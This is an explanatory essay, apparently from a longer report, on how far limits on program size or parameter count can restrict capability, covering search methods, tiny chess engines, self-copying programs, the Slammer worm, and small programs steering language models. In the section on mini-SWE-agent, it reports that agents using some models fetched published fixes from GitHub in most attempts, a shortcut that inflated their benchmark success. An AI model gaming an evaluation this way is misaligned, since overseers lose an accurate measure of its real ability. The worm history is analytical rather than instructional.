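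Universal search in its pure form is useless in practice. *Algorithmic Information Theory* calls it "nice in theory" but not applicable because of the huge constants. *The New AI* adds that Hutter's version may be just as infeasible, since an additive constant can also be too large. There is therefore no practical risk that a one-kilobyte program will find a way to break into a bank by searching through all programs.

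Practical programs search much less, considering moves in a game or steps in a plan instead of all possible programs, and they use a guide to decide what to try first. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* says that Levin's method inspired such practical techniques, which are nearly optimal within a limited set of candidates and lose little time.

One of these, Levin Tree Search, keeps Levin's formula almost unchanged. Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The guide, usually a trained neural network, gives each possible move a probability. The probability of a sequence of moves is the product of its moves' probabilities, and it replaces 2^−l(p) in Levin's formula. The search always continues from the position with the lowest value of moves made so far divided by the probability of that sequence.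 If a solution takes m moves and the guide gives it probability q, the search examines at most (m + 1)/q positions before finding one.

Suppose a puzzle takes 20 moves to solve, with four options at each move. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences of that length, so it takes 40 bits to specify one. If the guide gives the right move a probability of 0.8 every time, the solution has a probability of about 0.0115, and the search examines at most 1,821 positions. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the guide has shortened the description of the solution from 40 bits to about 6.4. The guide doesn't have to be right every time, because it also gives some probability to the other moves.

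Dividing a problem into parts can help even more. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that in effect begins a new search from every position it reaches and divides the effort between these searches. If a search starts just after the player has found a key or entered a new room, the difficulty of the remaining moves no longer multiplies the difficulty of the earlier ones. The programs learn how to divide the effort and can handle complex problems on which earlier methods that generate explicit subgoals fail.

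The quality of the guide limits the results. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses small language models as guides and compares Levin Tree Search with depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another. The budget was high enough for depth-first search to reach an answer on every problem. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of logic problems, Levin Tree Search got 70.4 per cent right and depth-first search got 49.0 per cent. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 18.6 and 15.6 per cent. On puzzles about stacking blocks in two moves, the 1-billion-parameter model got 8.9 per cent with either method.

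A strict size limit would not always rule out effective search, because for at least one hard task a good enough guide fits in a very small file. The limit would rule out the guide used in these experiments, which takes up gigabytes, but the search procedure is only a few lines long. Even if nobody writes a search into the program, training can produce a *learned optimiser*, a system that itself searches when it runs.

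### Chess in 4,096 bytes

A chess program considers the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. It usually can't follow a line to the end of the game, and no quick check can confirm that a move is best, so at some depth it stops and scores the position with a formula, for example by adding up the values of the pieces. It also skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. The formula and the rules for skipping lines are its stored knowledge, and it uses computing time to work out the rest.

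The Top Chess Engine Championship, a tournament for chess programs, has held several events for programs of at most 4,096 bytes. The entrants play above grandmaster level, according to Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k*. Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* reports that Ice4 won the fourth event with 43.5 points out of 48, without losing a game.

The best measurement of 4ku's strength is its rating on CCRL (2026), a list based on nearly two million games between chess programs. In May 2026, version 5.1 had a rating of 3059, plus or minus 14, from 1,389 games. Each side had the equivalent of two minutes plus one second per move on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. The games also used a book of opening moves and tables of solved endgames, neither of which counts towards the 4,096 bytes.

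Ratings on this list come from games between programs, so they aren't directly comparable with human ratings. A rule of thumb in *UCI_Elo*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, is to multiply the list's rating by 0.7 and add 840. That would put 4ku at about 2980, roughly 100 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any human has reached. The conversion could easily be off by more than 100 points, but together with Chessdom's description, it suggests that 4ku is at least as strong as the best human players at fast chess.

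Extra size does allow stronger play. Stockfish 17.1, the top program on the list, takes up tens of megabytes and is rated 3792 on eight processor cores. That is 733 points above 4ku, which would score about 1.5 points in 100 games against it, on average. A 4,096-byte limit would exclude the strongest chess programs but still allow one that beats nearly every human.

4ku is arguably not as small as its file size suggests. kz04px reports in *4ku* that the compact version takes up 3,937 bytes, but those bytes contain compressed source code. When someone starts the program, a script unpacks the code and passes it to a compiler, a much larger program already on the computer, which turns it into a form the processor can run. kz04px also offers an ordinary, larger build and says the two should play identically, except that the larger one is slightly slower.

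The compiler translates the program but contributes no knowledge of chess. Masaitis's *4k.c* presents a chess program of at most 4,096 bytes that the processor can run directly, without a compiler at launch or outside libraries.

The history of 4ku shows that a size limit only loosely determines a program's capability. When version 1.0 came out, Masaitis estimated in *4ku* that its strength was about 2600 on the same rating list. Version 5.1, which has the same 4,096-byte limit, is about 460 points stronger and would be expected to score about 93 points in 100 games against the original.

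## How can a few hundred bytes of code spread across the internet?

A few hundred bytes of code can spread across the internet because a program needs very few instructions to copy itself, and each computer it reaches supplies the power to send out more copies. In January 2003, a 376-byte program known as Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Its small size helped it spread through the internet faster than any earlier program.

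A self-copying program can be much simpler than a 4,096-byte chess program and still have large effects, because the number of computers running it keeps growing. The chess program runs on one computer and has to solve a hard problem to be useful.

### How a program can contain its own description

A machine can make a complete copy of itself, although this seems impossible at first. Suppose a robot can build anything from a blueprint and carries a blueprint of itself. Because the blueprint is part of the robot, it would have to include a drawing of itself, which would have to include a smaller drawing, and so on without end.

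The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the 1940s. His blueprint, or description, covers every part of the machine except the description itself. A scientist interviewed by Web of Stories lists the working parts as a builder, a copier and a control. The machine reproduces in three steps:

1. The builder reads the description and makes a new builder, copier and control.
2. The copier duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
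3. The control adds the duplicate to the new machine, which is then complete.

The machine uses one description twice, first as instructions and then as data. The description never has to describe itself, because the copier only reproduces its symbols. According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann said that there were simpler ways for a machine to copy itself, but he wanted machines that could also evolve. If an accident changes the description, the builder makes a changed machine and the copier passes the change on to later generations. Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, translating it into proteins and copying it when they divide.

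The same idea works for programs. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. By convention, a quine may not simply read the text from its own file. This one, in the language Python, is 33 bytes long:

`exec(s:='print("exec(s:=%r)"%s)')`

The text between the single quotation marks is the description. Python stores it as `s`, and `exec` then runs it as code. That code prints `exec(s:=`, then `s` in quotation marks, then a closing bracket, which reproduces the whole program. If a programmer adds more instructions inside the quotation marks, Python runs and copies those too. Making a program copy itself therefore adds only a few dozen bytes, however long the rest of it is.

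Most self-copying programs don't need this trick, because a computer keeps programs and data in the same memory. Its processor can run a string of bytes as instructions and also copy it as data. A program only has to find where it begins and ends, then copy everything in between.

### Self-copying programs that evolved to be shorter

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a small self-copying program that the biologist Tom Ray wrote for Tierra, a simulated computer in which such programs compete for memory and processor time. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, so each one takes five bits. Ray's original program, which he called the ancestor, had 80 instructions, or 400 bits. It found the markers at its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then began to run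 too. Of the 80 instructions, 48 served only as markers.

The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Once it was about 80 per cent full, Tierra began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also flipped bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that the programs copied. Most of these changes did not help, but a few produced programs that could copy themselves faster and so became more common.

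Ray could choose how much processor time Tierra gave to programs of different lengths. If they all received the same amount, short programs had an advantage because they had less to copy. Ray (1994) reports in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that when he favoured small sizes, the shortest program that could copy itself without help shrank from 80 instructions to 22 overnight, in more than 1,500 generations. The 22-instruction program was 110 bits long, or less than 14 bytes. It took 146 steps to make a copy, while the 80-instruction ancestor took 839, so it copied itself 5.75 times as fast.

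In the book *Out of Control*, Ray recalls that the shortest program he could write had 80 instructions, and that he thought evolution might reduce it to about 75. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heard about the result tried to match it by hand, but only got down to 31 instructions. Ray's original program had shown that 80 instructions were enough, but not that all of them were needed.

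Self-copying programs don't always shrink. When Ray gave programs time in proportion to their length, they stayed at around 80 instructions for a long period, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. When he favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

The shortest program wasn't always the fastest either. Each time the ancestor copied an instruction, it also had to check whether it had finished and go back to the start of its copying loop. Some of its descendants copied two or three instructions before each check. Ray (1996), in *efficient code*, gives figures for four programs, counting one byte of memory for each instruction:

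| Length | Instructions copied per loop | Steps per instruction copied | Total steps, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1 | 8.39 | 688 |
| 23 | 1 | 4.96 | 114 |
| 26 | 2 | 3.73 | 97 |
| 43 | 3 | 3.33 | 143 |

The 26-instruction program was longer than the 23-instruction one but could make a complete copy of itself in fewer steps.

Other programs became shorter by using their neighbours' code. In one case, one flipped bit changed the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. These offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so the offspring used the copying routine of any complete program nearby. Ray called them parasites. When they became too common, complete programs grew scarce, and many parasites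 could no longer find a copying routine within reach.

To keep Tierra safe, Ray ran its self-copying programs only on a simulated computer rather than relying on their small size. He worried that programs that evolved in a real computer's language might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate because their code would keep changing. On the simulated computer, the programs were just data to the real machine, like the text in a word processor.

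### A plant disease of 492 bits

Viroids are among the smallest self-copying things in nature. They are loops of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. RNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, so each can store two bits. *Pest categorisation of coconut cadang‐cadang viroid* (Bragard, Baptista and colleagues, 2023) describes a viroid that kills coconut palms. Its basic form has 246 nucleotides, or 492 bits, which is less than 62 bytes. A longer form has 301 nucleotides, or about 75 bytes.

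The viroid doesn't contain instructions for making any proteins. The palm's own cells copy it, and it spreads through the whole tree. The tree produces fewer and fewer nuts, its leaves turn yellow, and it eventually dies. Bragard and colleagues cite an estimate that the disease has killed about 40 million coconut palms in the Philippines, with a loss of about 100 US dollars per infected palm. If that loss applies to every dead tree, the total is about 4 billion dollars.

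This damage took most of a century. Growers first noticed the disease early in the 20th century, and an outbreak expands outward by only about half a kilometre a year. About one in 300 seeds from an infected palm carries the viroid, and researchers still don't know how it mainly spreads from tree to tree. Slammer was six times as long as the viroid but spread around the world in minutes, because it travelled over the internet.

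### The Slammer worm

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking on a link. The worm Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked computers running SQL Server, a Microsoft database program, or a smaller desktop version of it. David Litchfield, a security researcher, had discovered a flaw in this software in July 2002 that let a single message make a computer run part of that message as a program. Microsoft released a *patch* to correct the flaw before it became public, but six months later many computers still didn't have the patch.

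The worm only picked an internet address at random, sent a copy of itself there, and repeated this as fast as the computer and its connection allowed. If the address belonged to a computer with the flaw, that computer started doing the same. The worm's 376 bytes and the delivery information at the front made up a single 404-byte *packet*, the unit in which the internet carries data.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, worked out how fast it spread by monitoring blocks of internet addresses, some of which no computer was using. Hardly anything normally arrives at an unused address, so almost all the packets that did arrive came from the worm. The researchers could then scale up from the addresses they were watching to the whole internet. They found that:

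- In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.
- After about three minutes, the worm was trying more than 55 million addresses a second.
- Within ten minutes, it had infected more than 90 per cent of the computers that it could infect.

In the first half hour, researchers recorded packets from 74,856 infected addresses. The true number was higher, because some copies of the worm never tried any of the addresses the researchers were watching. The worm's author had made mistakes in its random number generator, so each copy could reach only part of the internet. But the copies started from different numbers, and together they covered all of it.

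Nobody knows who wrote Slammer. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) rates the author's programming skill as decent but not remarkable, and notes that much of the code came from an example that someone else had published. The worm's size still surprised Stuart Staniford, who co-wrote that paper and, the year before, another that predicted worms of this speed. He told IT World Canada that he had thought of an earlier worm, Code Red, as small at 4 kilobytes, and admitted to "a little failure of the imagination" about a worm of 376 bytes. A size limit based on his expectation would have been about ten times too high to exclude Slammer.

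### Harm without a harmful instruction

The worm disrupted services unrelated to databases. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions cancelled flights and interference with elections. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the terminals that 911 operators in Bellevue, Washington, used to enter call data.

Slammer caused this harm only by sending so many copies of itself. It had no *payload*, the extra code that many worms carry to delete files or steal passwords, for example. A single infected server could often send more data than its organisation's whole internet connection could carry, which cut off every other computer at the site. The flood of packets to so many different addresses also crashed network equipment, including several switches in the computer science department at the University of California, Berkeley.

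Most of the infected computers were unharmed. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *Sapphire/Slammer Worm Shatters Previous Speed Records for Spreading through the Internet* (2003), many operators shut them down, disconnected them, installed the patch and turned them back on. But Nicholas Weaver, another of the researchers, said that a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives. A small amount of extra code might therefore have been enough to destroy everything stored on 75,000 computers. No practical size limit would block that version but allow the original.

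### From one computer to 75,000

The speed of the outbreak follows from repeated doubling. If the worm started on one computer and kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have spread like this:

| Time | Doublings | Infected computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 1 |
| 34 seconds | 4 | 16 |
| 68 seconds | 8 | 256 |
| 102 seconds | 12 | 4,096 |
| 136 seconds | 16 | 65,536 |

Reaching 75,000 takes slightly more than 16 doublings, so the worm would have taken about 140 seconds if nothing had slowed it down.

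The doubling time depends on how often each copy finds a new victim. If 75,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers, a random guess would find one about once in 57,000 tries. Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy made about 4,000 tries a second on average in the early phase, so it would have found a victim about every 14 seconds. New copies also started searching immediately, which shortens the doubling time to 14 seconds multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), or roughly 10 seconds. This is close to the measured 8.5 seconds, and the two would match if there were about 88,000 vulnerable computers instead of 75,000.

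In general, as long as most of the vulnerable computers are still uninfected:

**doubling time ≈ 0.69 × number of addresses ÷ (tries per second × number of vulnerable computers)**

The worm's length doesn't appear in this formula, so it can affect the worm's spread only by changing a quantity that does. In Slammer's case, it changed the number of tries per second.

### Why a smaller worm spread faster

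Slammer sent packets as fast as each computer's connection allowed. Each packet was 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits, so a connection of a million bits a second could carry about 309 packets a second. The San Diego Supercomputer Center puts the figure at 300, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, puts it at 280. A connection a hundred times as fast could in theory carry over 30,000 packets a second, and the highest rate the researchers saw from one computer was 26,000.

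If Slammer's packet had been ten times as long, the slower connection could have carried only about 31 per second, and the faster one about 3,100. Each copy would have tried a tenth as many addresses, so the number of infected computers would have doubled every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. Reaching 75,000 computers would have taken 23 minutes instead of 140 seconds. A 400-byte limit on programs would have excluded this slower version but allowed the real Slammer.

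However, size accounts for only part of the difference between Slammer and earlier worms. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001, also tried random addresses:

| | Slammer | Code Red |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 376 bytes | about 4,000 bytes |
| Tries per second from each infected computer | about 4,000 | about 6 |
| Main limit on speed | capacity of the connection | waiting for replies |
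| Doubling time at first | 8.5 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Computers infected | at least 75,000 | more than 359,000 |
| Time to infect most of them | less than 10 minutes | about 12 hours |

The figures for Code Red fit the same pattern of growth. Going from one computer to 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, which at 37 minutes each is 11.4 hours.

Code Red's doubling time was about 260 times Slammer's, although its code was only about ten times as long. The main reason is that Code Red couldn't send its code to a computer until that computer replied to a connection request. Most random addresses never reply, so it usually waited until the attempt timed out. It kept many attempts going at once, but a computer can handle only so many. For example, if a worm can keep 100 attempts going and each takes 20 seconds to time out, it can try only five addresses a second, whatever its length and however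 fast its internet connection.

Slammer sent its whole program in the first packet and never waited for a reply. A version ten times as long that also didn't wait would have tried about 400 addresses a second on average, still nearly 70 times as many as Code Red. Code Red's length can't have slowed its search much, because it sent its 4 kilobytes only to computers that had already replied.

Slammer avoided waiting for replies mainly because a single message was enough to exploit the flaw. Its small size also helped, since the whole program had to fit in a packet. A worm that needs replies can also be fast if one part of the program sends requests at full speed while another handles the answers. Moore and colleagues say that this takes more effort to program but would allow any reasonably small worm to spread in a similar way, so they warn against treating Slammer's speed as a peculiarity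 of one flaw.

Code Red spread more slowly but infected nearly five times as many computers, because more computers had the flaw it exploited, not because of its length.

### What limited the outbreak

Slammer could infect only computers that ran the vulnerable software and lacked the patch, so their number limited its spread no matter how many packets it sent. Patching also slows a worm down, because its copies find fewer computers to infect. If half of the vulnerable computers had already been patched, the number of infections would have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, and the worm could have infected only half as many computers.

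However, a small number of vulnerable computers is no longer much protection against worms that try random addresses. Moore and colleagues estimate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 computers in under an hour. Before Slammer, security experts didn't think software on that few computers was at much risk, because each try was so unlikely to succeed.

The capacity of the networks limited how fast the worm could spread. If 75,000 copies had each kept up the early average of 4,000 tries a second, they would have made 300 million tries a second. The actual peak was a little over 55 million, or nearly 180 billion bits a second. The copies were competing for room on the same connections, and growth began to slow within a few minutes. Growth would have slowed somewhat anyway as more packets went to computers that already had the worm. With that effect alone, the worm would still have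 infected 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers about 165 seconds after it started.

Within an hour, many sites had begun to filter out the kind of packet that Slammer used, by telling their network equipment to discard it. This was unusually easy, because the packets were simple to recognise and hardly anyone needed that kind for anything important. If the worm had used the same kind of packet as ordinary web traffic, blocking those packets might have done more harm than the worm. The filters relieved the congestion, but according to Moore and colleagues filtering "did nothing to limit the spread of the worm", because almost every vulnerable computer was already infected.

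A worm that stopped sending packets after ten minutes could have been harder to deal with than Slammer. Moore and colleagues point out that it would have remained on more than 75,000 computers, ready to do damage later, and that identifying the attack might have taken hours or days. They conclude that defences have to work automatically, and they recommend that important networks prevent a few computers from using all the capacity. Weaver and colleagues estimate that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to act against Slammer. The large-scale response began two to three hours later.

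## How much of a small program's power comes from its surroundings?

Nearly all of a small program's power can come from its *surroundings*, meaning everything it can use that doesn't count towards its size, such as hardware, libraries, other models, data, networks and people. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes long, but it relied on other people's computers and network connections. A small program can now use a large language model too. One program with a core of about 100 lines solves 97 per cent of a set of real programming problems when it uses one model, and 8 per cent when it uses another.

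### A 51-byte program that names symbols

This Python program is 51 bytes long:

`import unicodedata;print(unicodedata.name(input()))`

A short Python program can print the official name of any symbol the user types. For example, ☃ gives SNOWMAN, and the Russian letter ж gives CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ZHE. The program works for tens of thousands of symbols because Python comes with a library, a collection of ready-made code and data, that contains all the names, roughly a megabyte of text. Without the library, the program would have to contain the names itself, and even compressed they would make it more than a thousand times as long.

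The 51 bytes are an upper bound on a *conditional description length*, written K(x | y), the length of the shortest program for x that can also use y. Here x is the ability to name symbols and y is the library. Apart from a small constant, two limits always hold:

**K(x | y) ≤ K(x) ≤ K(x | y) + K(y)**

Having y available can't make the shortest program longer, because a program can ignore y. A program without access to y can include a description of it, which adds about K(y) bits. A library y can therefore shorten a program by at most about K(y) bits, the length of the library's shortest description. Limiting the program's length does not limit K(y), because someone else supplies the library.

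### Why the choice of language matters

The symbol library comes with Python, so one could call it part of the language. In that case 51 bytes is an upper bound on the ordinary description length in Python, and the figure in a language without the names is far higher. As with any change of language, the difference is at most the length of a translator. The *invariance theorem* states this precisely. For any two languages that can express every program, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

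**|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c**

where K₁ and K₂ are the description lengths in the two languages.

To prove it, we can put a translator in front of the shortest program for x in language 2, so that the program runs in language 1. This adds the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is roughly the length of the longer translator.

Theorists can usually ignore the constant c because they study descriptions that can grow without end. If a description is a trillion bits long, a constant of 80 million bits changes its length by less than 0.01 per cent. But a safety limit is fixed, and c can be larger than the limit.

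For example, suppose a regulator wants to exclude a ten-megabyte program D, and someone makes a new language out of Python. In this language, a 0 followed by a Python program runs that program, and a 1 on its own runs D. The new language can express everything that Python can. Ordinary programs are one bit longer in it, but D shrinks from 80 million bits to one. The theorem still holds, but c may be about 80 million bits, which is 10,000 times a limit of one kilobyte.

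Installing D as a library has almost the same effect as inventing a language to do this. Ordinary computers contain powerful functions that a program can call in a few bytes. For instance, a short command can delete a folder and everything in it because the operating system's developers have already written the code that finds and removes the files.

A regulator could specify one exact version of one language, with a list of permitted libraries. The measured size would then be well defined, but it would apply only to computers with the same software. A program that is a megabyte long in the official language may be only a few bytes long on a machine that has the right library.

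### 545 bytes and a language model

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) measures how short a program can be if it can use a language model. It tests the idea that models learn nearly everything in *pre-training*, the long first stage of training on terabytes of text. On this view, *post-training*, the later stage that turns a model into a useful assistant, mostly brings out abilities the model already has.

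They define a task by its possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, an input might be a question about the total of three apples and two oranges, with a score of 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ is then

**C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program with an average score of at least δ on T**

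The conditional version, C(T, δ | θ), lets the program use a model's parameters, θ, without counting them toward its length. Subtracting it from C(T, δ) gives the information that the model contains about the task. These measures differ from ordinary description length in that the program must handle a range of inputs and may get some of them wrong.

No general method can calculate these lengths, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs in three ways and recorded how well each one did:

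- **Training on examples.** The program contains some solved problems in compressed form. It unpacks them, trains the model on them and uses the trained model to answer new questions. The model also does the compression, since text that it predicts well takes very few bits to store.
- **Adding parameters.** The researchers train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and the program contains only those. One version also learns how many extra parameters to use and how many bits to give each of them.
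- **Writing a prompt.** The program doesn't change the model. It puts a few solved examples in front of each question, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and stores this text in compressed form too.

The length of a program includes its Python script and any stored data or parameters, but not the work that went into finding them.

The study used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The developers of all three models publish the parameters, training data and code. In most experiments, the models had completed only the first stage of pre-training. The three main tasks were solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, translating English into French, and following instructions that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case. Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how closely it matched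 a reference translation.

On their own, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43.

Most of those bits are for routine steps, since a script that only loads the model and gives it the question takes 2,952 bits. The improvement in mathematics therefore took only 1,406 more bits, or 176 bytes, and the improvement in translation took 130 bytes. Olmo3-32B's parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than 100 million times the size of the 545-byte program.

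These programs work because of what the model has learned, not because of its size. Olmo3-7B is the same size before training, when its parameters are random, but the best program of any length that the researchers found for it then solved 1.1 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6 per cent after pre-training.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an even smaller addition, 13 numbers totalling 26 bytes, to adjust Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Each number controls the strength of fixed random changes in several parts of the network. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent.

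That gain depends heavily on the starting figure. Elsewhere in their paper, Morris and colleagues report that the model scored 88.2 per cent on the same problems before training and 91.8 per cent with 13 trained parameters. On a set of competition problems, the score rose more, from 30.0 to 54.5 per cent. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. A limit on additions may therefore have to become stricter as the available models grow, to exclude the same abilities.

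### When a program needs gigabytes

Some improvements take far more than a few hundred bytes. With pre-trained SmolLM3, scores on the mathematics problems kept rising until the program was about 50 billion bits long, or 6.2 gigabytes. This is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself, so a program of that length can contain a complete set of new parameters. The lengths at which scores stopped improving much in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments varied enormously:

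| Model | Task | Program length, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, pre-trained | mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Olmo3-7B, pre-trained | following instructions | 3.1 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B, pre-trained | mathematics | 625 kilobytes |
| Either model, post-trained | either task | 1.25 kilobytes |

Post-training cut the length needed in mathematics by a factor of about 500 for Olmo3-7B and about five million for SmolLM3. It also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent. Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included practice material for both tasks.

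A rule allowing people to add at most ten kilobytes to SmolLM3 would have kept the model well below its best score in mathematics before post-training, but would have made almost no difference afterwards.

All these lengths are only upper bounds, so they are a poor basis for a safety limit. A limit of 4,357 bits would exclude the program that reached 72.2 per cent, which is one bit longer, but it might still allow another program that did just as well.

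The lengths leave out Python and all its libraries, as well as the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that "this rule could be abused", because someone could move an entire program into a library and count only the line that calls it. They didn't do this, but a developer trying to get around a legal size limit would have a strong reason to.

The researchers couldn't estimate how long the shortest programs would be without a model, so they don't know how much information the models contributed. They suggest that the same measure could help developers decide whether to release a model's parameters. If access to the parameters hardly shortens the program needed for a dangerous task, the release doesn't make that task much easier.

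### An agent in 100 lines

An *agent* is a language model combined with a program that lets it take actions, such as editing files. According to its project page, *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, mini-SWE-agent needs only about 100 lines of Python for its core, plus some more code to connect it to a model and a computer. It works in a simple loop, which *You don't need long context* (2026) describes:

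1. The program sends the model a description of the task.
2. The model replies with one command for Bash, a standard text interface for controlling a computer.
3. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
4. The loop continues until the model submits its solution.

Nothing in this loop is specific to any one bug. The model decides which files to read, what is wrong and how to fix it, and Bash gives it access to the computer's other programs.

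Researchers often test the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A solution counts only if the corrected software passes tests. In July 2025, SWE-bench, the project that maintains the problems, reported that mini-SWE-agent scored 65 per cent. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed the same agent at 97.0 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 per cent with Command A, the weakest model on the list. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on these problems because the top scores are so close to the maximum.

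The figure of 100 lines covers only the core. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the whole agent at about 9,000 lines. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 5,000, and OpenAI's agent program Codex at about 1.1 million. *Harness Engineering* also compares the code of eleven agents and finds that more elaborate loops didn't predict higher scores. Most of the code in the large programs handles things other than the loop, such as safety and the user interface.

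Scores that developers report for different agents are hard to compare because they often come from different models. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same models in mini-SWE-agent and in Claude Code, Anthropic's much larger agent program. Averaged over four models, success rates on 445 problems from SWE-bench Verified differed by 0.2 percentage points. They also tested seven models on the 45 hardest problems and added a third agent program. Switching agent programs typically changed the outcome on 13 per cent of these problems, no more than running the same model and program twice. Switching models changed the outcome on 26 per cent.

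Between July 2025 and September 2026, the agent's core stayed at about 100 lines while better models raised its score by 32 points. A limit on the length of its code would therefore have done little to restrict what it could do.

### Counting everything a program can reach

A rule could count the surroundings too, by applying the limit to the combined size of the program, its libraries, any models it uses and all the data it can read.

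This is possible in a closed setting, and a machine learning contest came close to doing it. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a challenge in which more than 1,000 people tried to build the best language model that would fit in 16 megabytes, including its training code. According to the contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, the program couldn't download anything or use the network during evaluation, and any outside data it needed had to fit within the 16 megabytes.

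Even this contest let participants import outside Python libraries without counting them toward the size limit, "within reason", according to CodeSOTA's guide to the rules. Someone still had to judge which libraries were reasonable. Counting the libraries too would have meant counting Python and the operating system underneath them, which can take up tens of gigabytes on an ordinary laptop. A program that prints one word would then have almost the same total size as any other program on that laptop. A size limit would either ban them all or leave room for a great deal of extra code.

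If a size limit counts a program's surroundings as well as the program itself, a network connection adds every computer the program can contact. A weather app with unrestricted internet access can contact as many computers as the coding agent mini-SWE-agent can, so the limit would apply equally to both programs.

Liu and Han gave some of their agents internet access and found that it can matter a lot. Many of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified have published corrections on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code. In 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the correction for the bug it was working on. Among the scored attempts, the agent succeeded in 96 per cent of those where it fetched the correction, compared with 71 per cent of those where it never used the network. Claude models fetched the correction in only 4 of 445 attempts.

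Liu and Han discarded these results and repeated the tests with network equipment that blocked almost everything except the model. The published corrections are tiny compared with the rest of the internet, so counting bytes would hardly have revealed them. An inspector would have needed to know which pages mattered for each bug.

As with a program's input, nobody can know the total size of its surroundings in advance. A company can upgrade the model an agent calls without anyone changing the agent's code. Companies also don't have to disclose the size of their models, and outsiders can't work out the exact size from a model's answers. If the program can send e-mail, its surroundings include people, and nobody knows how to measure an expert's knowledge in bytes.

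The bytes a program receives are easy to count, or to cap in advance, but a short message can contain the result of a very long calculation. A remote computer that has spent a year testing keys can send the correct 54-bit key in seven bytes.

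## What does parameter count limit in a neural network?

A neural network's parameter count limits how much it can store, at roughly two to four bits per parameter, and how much arithmetic it does for each token it produces. It does not limit how many steps the network can run before it answers. One network with 7 million parameters runs the same two layers hundreds of times on each problem, and it scored higher on a well-known set of puzzles than a language model nearly 100,000 times its size. However, this network can only solve puzzles, and larger models store far more facts.

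### What extra parameters provide

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier in the text, and the layer then multiplies the result by stored parameters. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with a billion parameters does about 2 billion operations per token.

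The parameters also hold everything the model remembers from training. A model can't work out the year a particular museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store that year or do without it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that such a date takes about 9 bits, enough to pick one of about 500 plausible years.

### How many bits a parameter stores

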